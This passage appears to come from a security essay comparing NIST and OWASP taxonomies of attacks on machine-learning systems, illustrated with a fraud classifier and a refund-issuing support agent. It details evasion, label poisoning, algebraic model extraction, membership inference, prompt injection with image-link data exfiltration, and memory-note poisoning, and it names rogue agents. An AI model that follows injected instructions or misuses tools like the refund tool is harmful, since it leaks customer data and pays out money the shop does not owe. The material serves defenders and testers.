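| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013; .024 when aimed at chosen cases | Some training examples or their labels | A model that errs in general, or in the chosen cases |
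| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Queries to the model | The model's parameters, or a working copy |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Queries to the model | To learn whether a record was in the training data |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 direct; .015 indirect | A message to the model, or a document it will process | Output or actions that the developer did not intend |

NIST has flagged an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins, so anyone who copies identifiers into a threat model should check them against the chapters.

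*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), written at Japan's AI Safety Institute, criticizes NIST's taxonomy for having overlapping categories. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, has three identifiers because NIST sorts attacks by type of system and by the attacker's objective. The paper instead sorts by technique and lists eleven attacks, two of which it does not find in NIST's taxonomy. The number of attacks that a framework misses therefore depends partly on which taxonomy it is compared with.

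### Evasion

A fraudster who wants to evade the classifier looks for a version of the payment that scores low and still gets the goods. Let $x$ stand for the figures that describe the original payment, $f(x)$ for its score and $t$ for the score at which the company blocks a payment. The fraudster searches for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) < t$$

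Here $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. In research on images, the limit usually keeps the change too small for a person to notice. No person reviews most card payments, so the limit there depends on what the fraudster is willing to give up. A thief who wants a particular phone can choose another shop or another hour, but has little control over the price.

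Small changes can add up to a large effect, which is easiest to see in a logistic model. Such a model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Suppose the model has fifty inputs with a weight of 0.1 each, and the fraudster can lower every input by 0.2. Then $z$ falls by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$, and a payment that scored 0.60 now scores 0.36. If the company blocks payments that score 0.50 or more, this one goes through, although no single input has changed much. For a more complicated model, an attacker who has the weights can calculate how the score responds to each input and change every input slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

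Outsiders do not have the weights, but they can send a payment, change it, and keep the changes that help. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train their own model and work out the change on it, because an input that fools one model often fools another.

The fraud classifier is probably a harder target than an image classifier. The fraudster may see only "approved" or "declined", and each declined attempt can make a stolen card unusable. Some inputs, such as the number of recent payments on the card, come from the company's own records. Attack methods designed for images also tend to produce impossible inputs in fields such as network traffic, where the figures must be consistent with one another. Researchers have still demonstrated evasion against financial models.

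Real attackers often do without this mathematics. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used an optimisation method.

Researchers showed in 2004 that evasion could fool the linear models in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective method for neural networks. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still considered it an open problem to design a model that resists evasion and stays accurate. The usual countermeasure, training on manipulated examples, tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary ones.

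The classifier's code works as its programmers intended throughout the attack. But the boundary the model has learned between fraudulent and honest payments differs from the real one, and the fraudster looks for places where they differ. A code review won't find this difference because it isn't in any line of code.

### Poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and requires the attacker to influence some of the examples or their labels. At the payment company, an attacker can do this without breaking in, because customers supply the labels.

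A toy version of the classifier shows the effect. It uses only the payment amount and blocks everything above a threshold, which the company sets halfway between the average honest payment and the average fraudulent one. In the second row of the table, two customers falsely report honest payments of $50 and $60 as fraud. In the third row, the labels are correct except that nobody reports two real frauds, of $140 and $150, so the company records them as honest.

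| Labels | Recorded as honest | Recorded as fraud | Averages | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 140, 150, 160, 170, 180 | 40 and 160 | 100 |
| Two false reports | 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 140, 150, 160, 170, 180 | 30 and 130 | 80 |
| Two missing reports | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 140, 150 | 160, 170, 180 | 70 and 170 | 120 |

After the false reports, the company blocks an honest payment of 90 dollars that it would have approved before, and after the missing reports it approves a fraudulent payment of 110 dollars. A fraudster can cause the second error by opening a card account under an invented name, spending the money and never reporting the fraud.

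Two wrong labels out of ten is a large share. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may need to flip many labels to degrade a whole model, and that the damage usually shows up in standard accuracy measures. To detect the damage this way, the team needs labels it can trust. In the example with false reports, the old and new thresholds each match eight of the ten recorded labels, so comparing them on that week's data gives the team no reason to prefer the old one.

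An attacker with a narrower aim needs fewer examples. If competitors of a small shop report a few dozen of its sales as fraud, the model may learn to flag that shop's legitimate sales while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cite a proof that some attacks on a subgroup of the data have no general defence.

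Attackers rarely get this kind of access to a model's training, but Vassilev and colleagues list several real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted slightly altered samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which then misclassified the family. All three systems kept learning from outsiders' input after release, as the fraud classifier does every week.

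The support agent's language model is exposed in a different way, through its training data. Its developer probably trained it on web pages, and some published datasets list only the pages' addresses, not their text. An attacker can buy a listed domain after its owner lets it expire, and replace the pages.

The training program does not have to contain a bug in any of these cases, because it is supposed to fit the model to its data. If the company made a mistake, it was to treat customers' reports as the truth, but it has few other sources of labels.

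### Model extraction

An attacker who extracts a model uses its answers to reconstruct it. For the logistic model above, the reconstruction is school algebra. Since the score depends only on $z$, anyone who knows the exact score can calculate $z$:

$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The attacker chose each input $x$ and received $f(x)$, so the unknowns are the $d$ weights and the constant. Each query yields one linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so the attacker needs $d+1$ queries, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

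An easy choice is to send one query with every input at zero, then one query for each input, with only that input set to one. Suppose a model has two inputs. The query with both at zero returns 0.1192, so $b = -2$. The query with only the first input at one returns 0.2689, so $w_1 + b = -1$ and $w_1 = 1$. The query with only the second input at one returns 0.7311, so $w_2 + b = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. These three queries reveal the whole model. A model with thirty inputs would take 31 queries, few enough to stay under any rate limit that a busy shop could tolerate.

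Rounding the scores to two decimals hardly helps in this example. The same calculation with 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73 gives weights of 1.00 and 2.99. Rounding causes larger errors in the calculated weights when scores are near 0 or 1, but an attacker can pick queries that score in the middle.

The calculation works only if the attacker knows that the model is logistic, knows how the company turns a payment into numbers, and can set every input freely. The count of recent payments is again an obstacle, because the company computes it. A dishonest shop with access to the scoring interface is a more likely attacker than a thief with one card, because it receives the scores.

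Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction of machine-learning models is impossible, and another that producing even a functionally equivalent copy can require prohibitive computation. Those results are consistent with the algebra. In a neural network with hidden layers, for example, different sets of weights can produce identical answers, so no query can reveal which set the owner has. A logistic model has no hidden layers, and if its inputs can vary freely, any two different sets of weights will score at least one payment differently.

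The impossibility results are also less reassuring than they seem, because an attacker rarely needs an exact copy. Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first such thefts against several online services, whose models included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. More recently, Carlini and colleagues used the public interfaces of some commercial language models to recover one layer of each, up to symmetries of the kind just described. The layer is a small part of the model, but the developers had not published it.

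A fraudster who has a copy of the fraud model's weights can work out offline which payment would evade detection, without using up cards on failed attempts. The scoring interface, meanwhile, has only returned correct scores to a registered customer.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. This may not reveal much if the record is a payment, but if the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

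The simplest test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the right answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so a record in the training set tends to have a lower loss than a similar record outside it. The attacker picks a cutoff $\tau$ and declares a record a member of the training set if its loss $\ell$ is below $\tau$. Yeom and colleagues, who introduced this version, used the average training loss as the cutoff.

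A fraud model that trained on a legitimate 3,000-dollar payment made at 4 a.m. might give it a fraud score of 0.05, for a loss of $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. A model that did not train on it might give it a score of 0.40, for a loss of $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$. A test that labels payments with a loss below 0.2 as training data would be correct in both cases.

The test does badly on ordinary records. A weekly grocery payment may score 0.01 whether or not it was in the training data, and the test labels it a member either way. Later methods therefore adjust the cutoff for each record. In one, the attacker trains several imitation models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the real model's output resembles. The attacker needs similar data to do this, which a competing payment company would have.

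The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the result. In its basic form, it ensures that the chance of flagging a true member is at most $e^{\beta}$ times the chance of flagging an outsider, where the developer chooses $\beta$. Small values reduce accuracy, so developers often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes $e^{\beta}$ about 330 million. At that level, the formula alone guarantees almost no protection. The real protection may be much better but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is difficult to estimate.

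Membership inference is the clearest case of an attack without a coding error. The attacker exploits the fact that training worked.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection looks more familiar because it most resembles SQL injection, in which outside input changes a database command. Both become possible when a developer combines trusted text with text from a stranger. A direct attacker needs only a chat window, while an indirect attacker needs a way to put text where the application will read it, such as in a product review.

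The shop's order page looks up orders with a database query that the developer has mostly written in advance, leaving a gap for the order number. A vulnerable application pastes in whatever the customer typed and sends the finished text to the database. The database uses the grammar of SQL to distinguish commands from values, so a quotation mark in the customer's input can end the value early and cause the database to treat the rest of the input as part of the command.

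When the support agent answers an email, the application pastes the email after the developer's instructions. The language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. No grammar marks where the developer's text ends, so a sentence in the email that resembles an instruction affects the prediction as an instruction does.

Developers can completely prevent SQL injection in a query by parameterising it. The application sends the command with a placeholder, and the database fixes the command's structure before filling in the value, so it treats quotation marks in the value as ordinary characters. This holds for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

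Prompts have no equivalent of the placeholder in a SQL query. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around the email or training the model to give priority to their own text. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

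Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection and SQL injection similar because both arise where instructions and data share a channel. David C agrees about the cause but thinks the comparison is dangerous. Security engineers who have spent years eliminating SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have one proper fix too, and look for it or buy a product that claims to be it.

A caveat about SQL would strengthen his case. A parameterised query protects the structure of the command but does not check whether the value is legitimate. A customer can still enter someone else's order number, so the shop also needs an ownership check. Similarly, even a language model that separated instructions from data perfectly could accept an email's false claim that a parcel never arrived.

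MITRE's classification is closer to the older view. Its name for the weakness, improper neutralization, suggests that proper neutralization is possible, and MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective. But MITRE also acknowledges that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from others. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Sanitisation works when a program accepts only CWE numbers, but customers' emails have no fixed format, so David C's warning applies to them. The agent's developer makes no coding error by putting those emails in the prompt.

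David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as developers add language models to most applications. OWASP moved Injection from third place to fifth in the 2025 Top Ten, while reports of prompt injection continue. A record from August 2026, filed under MITRE's weakness number for prompt injection, describes an attack that bypassed the consent check on a command-line tool in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. The record applies to versions before 0.8.0, so the fix was apparently in the software around the model.

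### The argument that AI is software

That repair supports an objection to treating these attacks as a separate field. On this view, an AI system is a program that accepts input from strangers, and engineers have known for decades how to build safely around a part they cannot trust. Three old principles seem to apply. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. Confused-deputy analysis means identifying on whose behalf a privileged program is acting. Distrust of input means checking anything from outside before relying on it.

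Vassilev and colleagues write that "since AI is software", it inherits many of the weaknesses of the software supply chain, and they suggest designing applications on the assumption that an exposed model will produce malicious output. In *FRAME*, by contrast, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) claim that conventional methods of risk assessment do not consider the weaknesses peculiar to machine learning. They are presenting their own method, though, and part of it is ordinary threat modelling. Their questionnaire asks how easily a particular attacker could manipulate the model's input and how much harm a wrong output would do. They then match the answers to a specialised catalogue of attacks, which a conventional assessor would lack.

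How far the old principles reach depends on the attack.

They help most against prompt injection. David C proposes treating the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but a language model will remain open to confusion, so the developer should limit what it can do. He endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent answering an email from an unknown sender could then quote the public returns policy, but it could not call the refund tool, even if the email contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund.

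If the shop applied the rule strictly, it would inconvenience honest customers and limit what the agent can do. Customers who write by email would have to log in to get a refund. In the chat window, the agent would lose the refund tool as soon as the application retrieved a stranger's product review, and any notes from that conversation would carry the restriction into the next one. The developer could have a second model without tools read the reviews and pass on only a star rating. Vassilev and colleagues mention designs of this kind, which give several models different permissions or use narrow interfaces to untrusted sources. The star rating, like the check on CWE numbers, works because the format is fixed.

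A planted review could still make the agent recommend a fraudulent product, because replying to customers is the one privilege it needs. So least privilege greatly limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent all of it.

General security rules defend against only some poisoning. Access controls keep outsiders away from the training store. Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file's contents, reveal whether somebody has replaced a web page since the publisher compiled the dataset. If the company distrusts input, it will also treat a fraud report as only a claim, but it still won't know how many false claims the threshold can absorb or which ones to drop. One method from the machine-learning literature leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. An engineer would be unlikely to derive that method from a general rule about validating input.

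To hinder extraction, the company could apply least privilege and stop returning scores, since shops only need to know whether a payment went through. The attacker could then no longer use the algebra above, but could take one payment that the company approves and one that it declines, and search between them for the point where the decision flips. Halving the interval twenty times locates that point to within a millionth of the original distance. For a logistic model with thirty inputs, thirty suitable points determine the boundary, so the attack takes about 600 queries instead of 31, again assuming that the attacker can set the inputs freely. Query limits and alarms for suspicious queries would slow the attack further, though Vassilev and colleagues expect determined attackers to get around both.

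The principles do little about evasion. The company can check that the amount is positive and the card exists, but an evasive payment will pass these checks because it is a real payment with accurate details. The company also cannot take away the model's power to approve payments, because that is what the model is for. It can require a code from the cardholder's phone for any payment above 500 dollars, whatever the score. This is worth doing because it limits the loss from each success, but the fraudster can still search for payments below 500 dollars that the model will approve.

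The three principles do even less about membership inference. Hiding the scores prevents the simple test on the loss, but researchers have built versions of the attack that need only the model's decisions. The company could restrict who may send queries, but the attacker may be one of the shops it has to admit. Leaving sensitive records out of the training data does work, but the model then can't learn from them. Any other defence has to change the training itself, as differential privacy does, and none of the three principles would lead an engineer to do that.

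### Design principles and the Top Ten

If the "AI is software" argument is persuasive for prompt injection, the reason is the security principles behind it, which the Top Ten contains only in fragments. Those fragments earned the list partial credit for the refund tool. A designer can apply a principle to any new component, including one that did not exist when the principle was first stated. The Top Ten records mistakes that people have already made and classified, and a team can work through it without considering how the principles apply to a new component.

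A tester who works through the Top Ten may find nothing to report about the support agent's refund account, because nobody assigned its privileges incorrectly. A designer who asks on whose behalf the agent is acting finds that the answer changes with every email. The old principles are therefore a good reason to involve such a designer, but they are little help in judging an agent whose owner can show only that it passed a Top Ten test.

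## What OWASP's lists for language models and agents add

OWASP publishes two further lists for systems like the support agent. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models, and OWASP (2026) released its third edition on August 3, 2026. Its identifiers run from LLM01 to LLM10 and need a year attached because their meanings can change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, as Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, points out. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents and dates from December 2025. Its identifiers run from ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

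The LLM list has also grown from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Citadelo, a company that sells penetration tests. Much of the added value depends on whether the controls in those pages are specific enough that two testers examining the same system would agree on whether it has them.

The table compares each entry with the web Top Ten. It lists the main controls that Respan, Citadelo and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026) report from the document.

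| Entry | Relation to the web Top Ten | Main control | Specific enough to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | No counterpart | Limit what a fooled model can reach | The limits, yes; the model's resistance, only by sampling |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Extends A01 | Classify and redact every channel, including logs and tool calls | Yes for known secrets, no for memorised training data |
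| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Extends A01 and A06 | Fewer tools, the user's own permissions, approval of high-impact actions | Yes |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Extends A03 and A08 | Signatures and hashes for models and adapters | Yes for a file's origin, no for its behaviour |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | No counterpart | Validate data; retrain or replace a poisoned model | Hardly |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Extends A06 | Token limits, spending caps, limits on loops | Yes |
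| LLM07 Misinformation | No counterpart | Check claims before acting on them | Yes for actions, hardly for free text |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Extends A01 and A02 | Keep secrets and access decisions out of the prompt | Yes |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Extends A01 | Apply permissions during retrieval | Yes for separation between customers |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Restates A05 | Validate or encode output for its destination | Yes |

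Of the ten entries, one restates a web risk, six extend web risks, and three have no web counterpart. HackerDNA similarly calls seven of the ten "recognizable web problems wearing new clothes", although it explains only four of them. The sorting involves judgement. Poisoning, for example, could count as an extension of A08 if it always required tampering with a file, but the false fraud reports show that poisoned data can be authentic.

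### Web risks restated and extended

Improper Output Handling is the same flaw that let a script run in the employee's browser. The 2026 edition adds some destinations for the model's output that a web developer might overlook, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Terminals interpret certain character sequences as commands, and some chat windows automatically fetch any image that a reply links to. An attacker who has fooled the model can make it put a customer's address in the link to an image on the attacker's server, and the customer's browser sends the address when it requests the image. A tester can check for this by making the agent produce a reply with a link to a server the tester controls and seeing whether a request arrives.

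Excessive Agency covers the refund tool with too much authority and goes further than the web Top Ten's entries on privilege. OWASP divides the cause into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Citadelo's example is a tool that summarises email. It has too much functionality if it can also send email, too many permissions if it can send as any user, and too much autonomy if it sends without approval. By the same analysis, the shop's tool would refund only the card that paid for the order, act with the permissions of the customer in the conversation, and need an employee's approval for refunds above a certain amount.

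The agent's privileges looked correct to a Top Ten tester because the agent serves every customer. OWASP's advice to run tools in the user's context closes this gap, because the tester then judges privileges by what the customer in the conversation is allowed to do. A tester can call the refund tool directly with one customer's session and another customer's order number, and the tool should refuse. This test doesn't involve a language model, so it gives the same result every time.

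Respan also reports advice to route privileged calls through a deterministic policy engine, a program with fixed rules that rechecks "intent and arguments" just before execution. The arguments are easy to check, but intent is harder because a refund call is the same whether the parcel never arrived or the customer falsely reported it missing.

The Unbounded Consumption entry adds the missing control for the runaway token bill. Citadelo lists token-aware cost controls, hard spending caps and circuit breakers, which stop an agent that loops or calls itself too deeply. In the earlier example of a fifty-step loop, a cap of 200,000 tokens per task would stop the agent after thirteen steps, when it had used 182,000 tokens. A tester can check the control by starting such a loop and reading the bill.

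OWASP now includes model theft in the same entry, as a consequence of uncontrolled inference. Limiting queries works against an attacker who needs millions of answers to imitate a language model, but does little against the algebraic extraction of a logistic model, which takes only 31 queries and costs almost nothing.

Supply Chain extends the web category to model files and adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. Developers download adapters from strangers, much as they download packages. They can use signatures and hashes to check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Model cards, the descriptions published with models, state where a model came from but do not prove it. HackerDNA adds that a safer file format removes the danger of code running when a model loads, but the model's own computations can still contain a backdoor. A team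 can therefore test a control for this entry, but the remaining risk falls under poisoning.

The entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure adds more channels through which data can leak. Respan's list includes the arguments of tool calls, the model's written reasoning, logs, and response times. A team can plant an invented customer record in the shop's data and then check all these channels for it. This test doesn't cover data the model memorised during training, because the shop did not train the model and has no list of secrets to search for. HackerDNA recounts a November 2023 attack in which researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a word over and over, until it produced more than 10,000 passages from its training data for about 200 dollars.

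The Vector and Embedding Weaknesses entry concerns vector databases, such as the one that holds the shop's documents. Many of them search all customers' documents first and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. Customers never see each other's documents, but the number of results and the response time can reveal that a document exists. Applying permissions before the search fixes this, and a tester with two accounts can check the fix. The entry also includes less familiar attacks, such as reconstructing a text from the list of numbers that represents its meaning.

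### From leaked system prompts to hidden context

The 2025 edition had an entry called System Prompt Leakage, about attackers who get a model to recite the developer's instructions. OWASP renamed it Hidden Context Exposure in 2026 and widened it to cover everything the application gives the model that the user is not supposed to see. For the support agent, this includes retrieved policy documents, descriptions of the lookup and refund tools, and the rules for handing a conversation to an employee.

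OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover the entire system prompt, and that its contents "should not be considered a secret", as Invicti quotes the document. SecureFlag, a company that trains developers, explains that a leaked prompt often reveals credentials or shows that the application relies on the model to enforce a rule, while the prompt's wording is rarely the real problem.

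The floor only partly covers the extraction of hidden context because some confidential text seemed to need to stay in the prompt, such as the largest refund the agent may give without approval. Under the new entry, the limit can stay in the prompt, but the refund tool has to enforce it. A customer who extracts the limit can then ask for slightly less, which is a nuisance. If the rule were only in the prompt, a customer who talked the model out of it could get a refund of any size.

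The team can test this directly by giving the tester the complete context, including the tool descriptions, and asking what the tester can now do that an ordinary customer cannot. The answer indicates how severe a disclosure would be. Invicti reports that OWASP's severity scale for the entry runs from informational to critical, depending on what the disclosure makes possible.

### Prompt injection and poisoning

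According to HackerDNA, OWASP begins its advice on preventing prompt injection by conceding that no reliable method exists. OWASP still lists input filters but gives them lower priority. The entry now also covers instructions hidden in images and audio, and text in invisible Unicode characters that an employee reviewing an email would never see.

Willison (2025) argues that a defence which stops 99% of injections is not comparable to the repair for SQL injection. A developer who has made a mistake with parameterised queries can correct it and be fully protected again. An attacker can also keep trying. If each of 100 differently worded emails has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

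$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The 2026 edition therefore borrows a check from Willison that concerns the system around the model. An agent is in danger when it can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can send information outside the system, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* had already described an attack on a customer-support chatbot with much the same combination, in which the attacker's message makes the chatbot query private data and send emails. The shop's agent also has all three abilities.

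A team can verify that any one of them is absent by reading the list of tools, so this control is testable, even though the threat has no complete fix. HackerDNA says that removing one "closes" the high-impact path, which is true for data theft but too strong for an agent that can pay out money. If the shop removed the agent's access to all private data, a hidden instruction in an email could still trigger a refund, and the controls under Excessive Agency would have to stop it.

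Poisoning has the weakest control on the list. HackerDNA describes the remedy as revalidating the data and retraining or replacing the model, all of which depend on someone noticing the poisoning first. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, testers will not find it by trying phrases, because there are a trillion candidates. They can verify that the team knows where its data came from, which is useful but is weak evidence about the model itself.

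### Whether misinformation belongs on a security list

Misinformation is wrong output that is credible enough for somebody to act on. Practitioners who voted on the 2026 ranking placed it near the bottom, and there is a reasonable argument for leaving it out. When the agent invents a ninety-day returns policy, nobody has attacked the shop or crossed a boundary. The product team would fix the fault with better documents and more evaluation, as it would fix an agent that was rude. Including every wrong answer could also make a security list too broad to help developers, which is the problem Tanya Janca saw in "poor code quality".

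OWASP replies that models now take actions as well as produce text. When output triggers a tool, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", as quoted by Invicti, and OWASP adds that incident records show this more often than voters expected. For example, an agent that invents a ninety-day refund policy causes a complaint if it only tells a customer about it, but if it then calls the refund tool, it pays out money that the shop does not owe.

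The reply is convincing for agents that act, but less so for a chatbot whose answers a person reads. Even there, an attacker can exploit errors that a model makes predictably. HackerDNA describes one such attack, called slopsquatting. Coding assistants invent names of software packages that do not exist, which is a quality problem until attackers register those names. A developer who then follows the assistant's suggestion installs malware.

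OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommended retrieving information from trusted databases, training the model further, and encouraging users to check what they read. Citadelo reports that OWASP added two recommendations in 2026. Developers should ground claims in authoritative sources before the system acts on them, and they should separate generation from execution, in a pattern OWASP calls Claim-Check-Act.

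For a return, the model would output the claim that order 4711 is within the return period. The application would calculate the days since delivery from its own database and release the refund only if there were thirty or fewer. A tester can check this control by submitting an order that is sixty days old. The control is much vaguer when the false statement appears only in a reply, because a program would have to find the factual claims in the prose and know where to check each one. One of the twenty threats, a confident false statement of policy, is such a case. OWASP names it, but a tester would struggle to say whether a given shop had implemented the control.

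### A system in which "nothing important breaks"

The project's leaders open the 2026 edition by telling developers to design systems so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. According to ReversingLabs (2026), a software security company, the leaders see this approach throughout the list. In the September announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, also spoke of assuming that AI will sometimes fail and "putting enforceable controls around" it (OWASP, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had given similar advice the previous December, which Security Boulevard (2025) summarized in the headline *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead*.

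Readers with a background in application security may find much of this familiar. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by Mend.io, a vendor of application security tools, welcomes this, arguing that least privilege, short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval of irreversible actions have been available for twenty years and transfer to AI systems. Most of the testable controls in the table support this view. For example, someone who has never used a language model could write the check on order ownership or the cap on refunds.

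That engineer might still put the refund limit in the prompt. On an ordinary server, configuration that users cannot open is private, so an engineer can reasonably store a business rule there. A prompt looks like configuration, but OWASP's list explains why the rule does not belong in it. The same engineer would know to limit requests but might count messages instead of tokens. The controls are mostly old, and the list adds an account of where a language model makes them necessary. By the grades used for the twenty threats, this counts as controlled coverage, since the floor did not lead the engineer to those places.

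As Mend.io also stresses, a company cannot limit the permissions of components it doesn't know about, and few large companies have a reliable inventory of the AI systems their own teams have set up. The system around the model also includes databases, sessions and access checks. If those have the faults that the web Top Ten describes, a fooled model can do a lot of damage, so the overlay depends on the web Top Ten more than its separate publication suggests.

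It is less obvious which component should contain the damage. Mend.io argues that a component cannot limit its own damage, and that a second model from the same family is likely to share its blind spots. HackerDNA raises a similar concern about using one model to check another, since an attacker can send input to both. Mend.io sells independent checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the refund cap gives the argument some support, because it is a fixed rule in the payment code that an attacker's email cannot change.

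Each company also has to define "important" for itself, because OWASP cannot do so for every company. Even if the shop has limited every tool and removed all secrets from the prompt, a fooled agent can still tell a customer to call a fraudster's number. If the shop considers that harm important, permissions alone will not satisfy OWASP's advice. The team would also need to restrict the phone numbers and links in the agent's replies, for example by having the application insert them from a fixed list and remove any that the model writes.

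### The model as component and as actor

The 2026 edition is the first to mark a boundary between OWASP's two AI lists. The LLM Top 10 applies while the model is a component inside an application. Invicti explains that the Agentic Top 10 applies once the model becomes an actor that can use tools, remember earlier sessions and change things in other systems. Respan notes that many real incidents fall on this boundary, and OWASP advises developers to read both lists.

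Mend.io applies the distinction by asking whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps anything between sessions, and what it can write to. The support agent is an actor by all three criteria. If the shop removed the refund tool and the saved notes and had the model only draft replies for an employee, the model would be a component, although the emails it read would be just as untrustworthy.

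The two lists overlap at Excessive Agency, which is on the component list even though a model without tools cannot have excessive agency in OWASP's sense. The entry therefore becomes relevant at about the point where the agentic list starts to apply, and OWASP cross-references it to the Agentic Top 10. For the refund tool, a team will find overlapping advice in both documents and should avoid counting it as two controls.

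### The ten agentic risks

OWASP (2025) presents the agentic entries as responses to real incidents. For ASI01 it cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. For ASI02 it cites Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, as a case in which legitimate tools produced destructive results. The short descriptions below draw on OWASP's announcement and on summaries from Auth0, a login services company, and from ai-era.pages.dev (*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*).

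| Entry | What goes wrong | Relation to the web Top Ten |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do | No counterpart |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Extends A01 and A06 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended scope, for instance with leaked credentials | Extends A01 and A07 |
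| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain | Tools or other agents that it loads while running are compromised | Extends A03 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates and runs an attacker's command | Restates A05 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted data in memory distorts later decisions | No counterpart |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | Restates A07 and A08 |
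| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads and grows across connected agents | Extends A10 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent is persuasive | No counterpart |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended behaviour | No counterpart |

The principle behind the list is "least agency", which Aikido, another security vendor, summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Unlike least privilege, it also limits how much the agent may decide by itself. An agent with the right permissions can still violate it, for example by issuing forty correct-looking refunds in a row without human review.

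Two testers could easily disagree about whether an agent has the minimum autonomy, so the team has to choose its own numeric limits for them to check. Examples are one refund per conversation, ten tool calls per task, and an employee's approval above 50 dollars. Some other entries are easier to turn into tests. For ASI07, a tester can send one agent a forged message in another's name and check that the receiver rejects it. ASI05 calls for running agent-written code in an isolated environment, and a tester can try to reach the network from inside it.

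ASI06 covers the injected instruction in the support agent's memory, which the floor did not cover. The planted note is hard to find because a note such as "this customer prefers refunds without questions" contains no code or suspicious characters and might be true. ASI09 describes a similar problem for human reviewers. Requiring an employee to approve large refunds provides little protection if the employee approves whatever the agent explains well, so this entry casts doubt on human approval, a control that the LLM list recommends.

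In September 2026 OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated document meant to extend OWASP's guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running.

### Rogue agents and threats without an attacker

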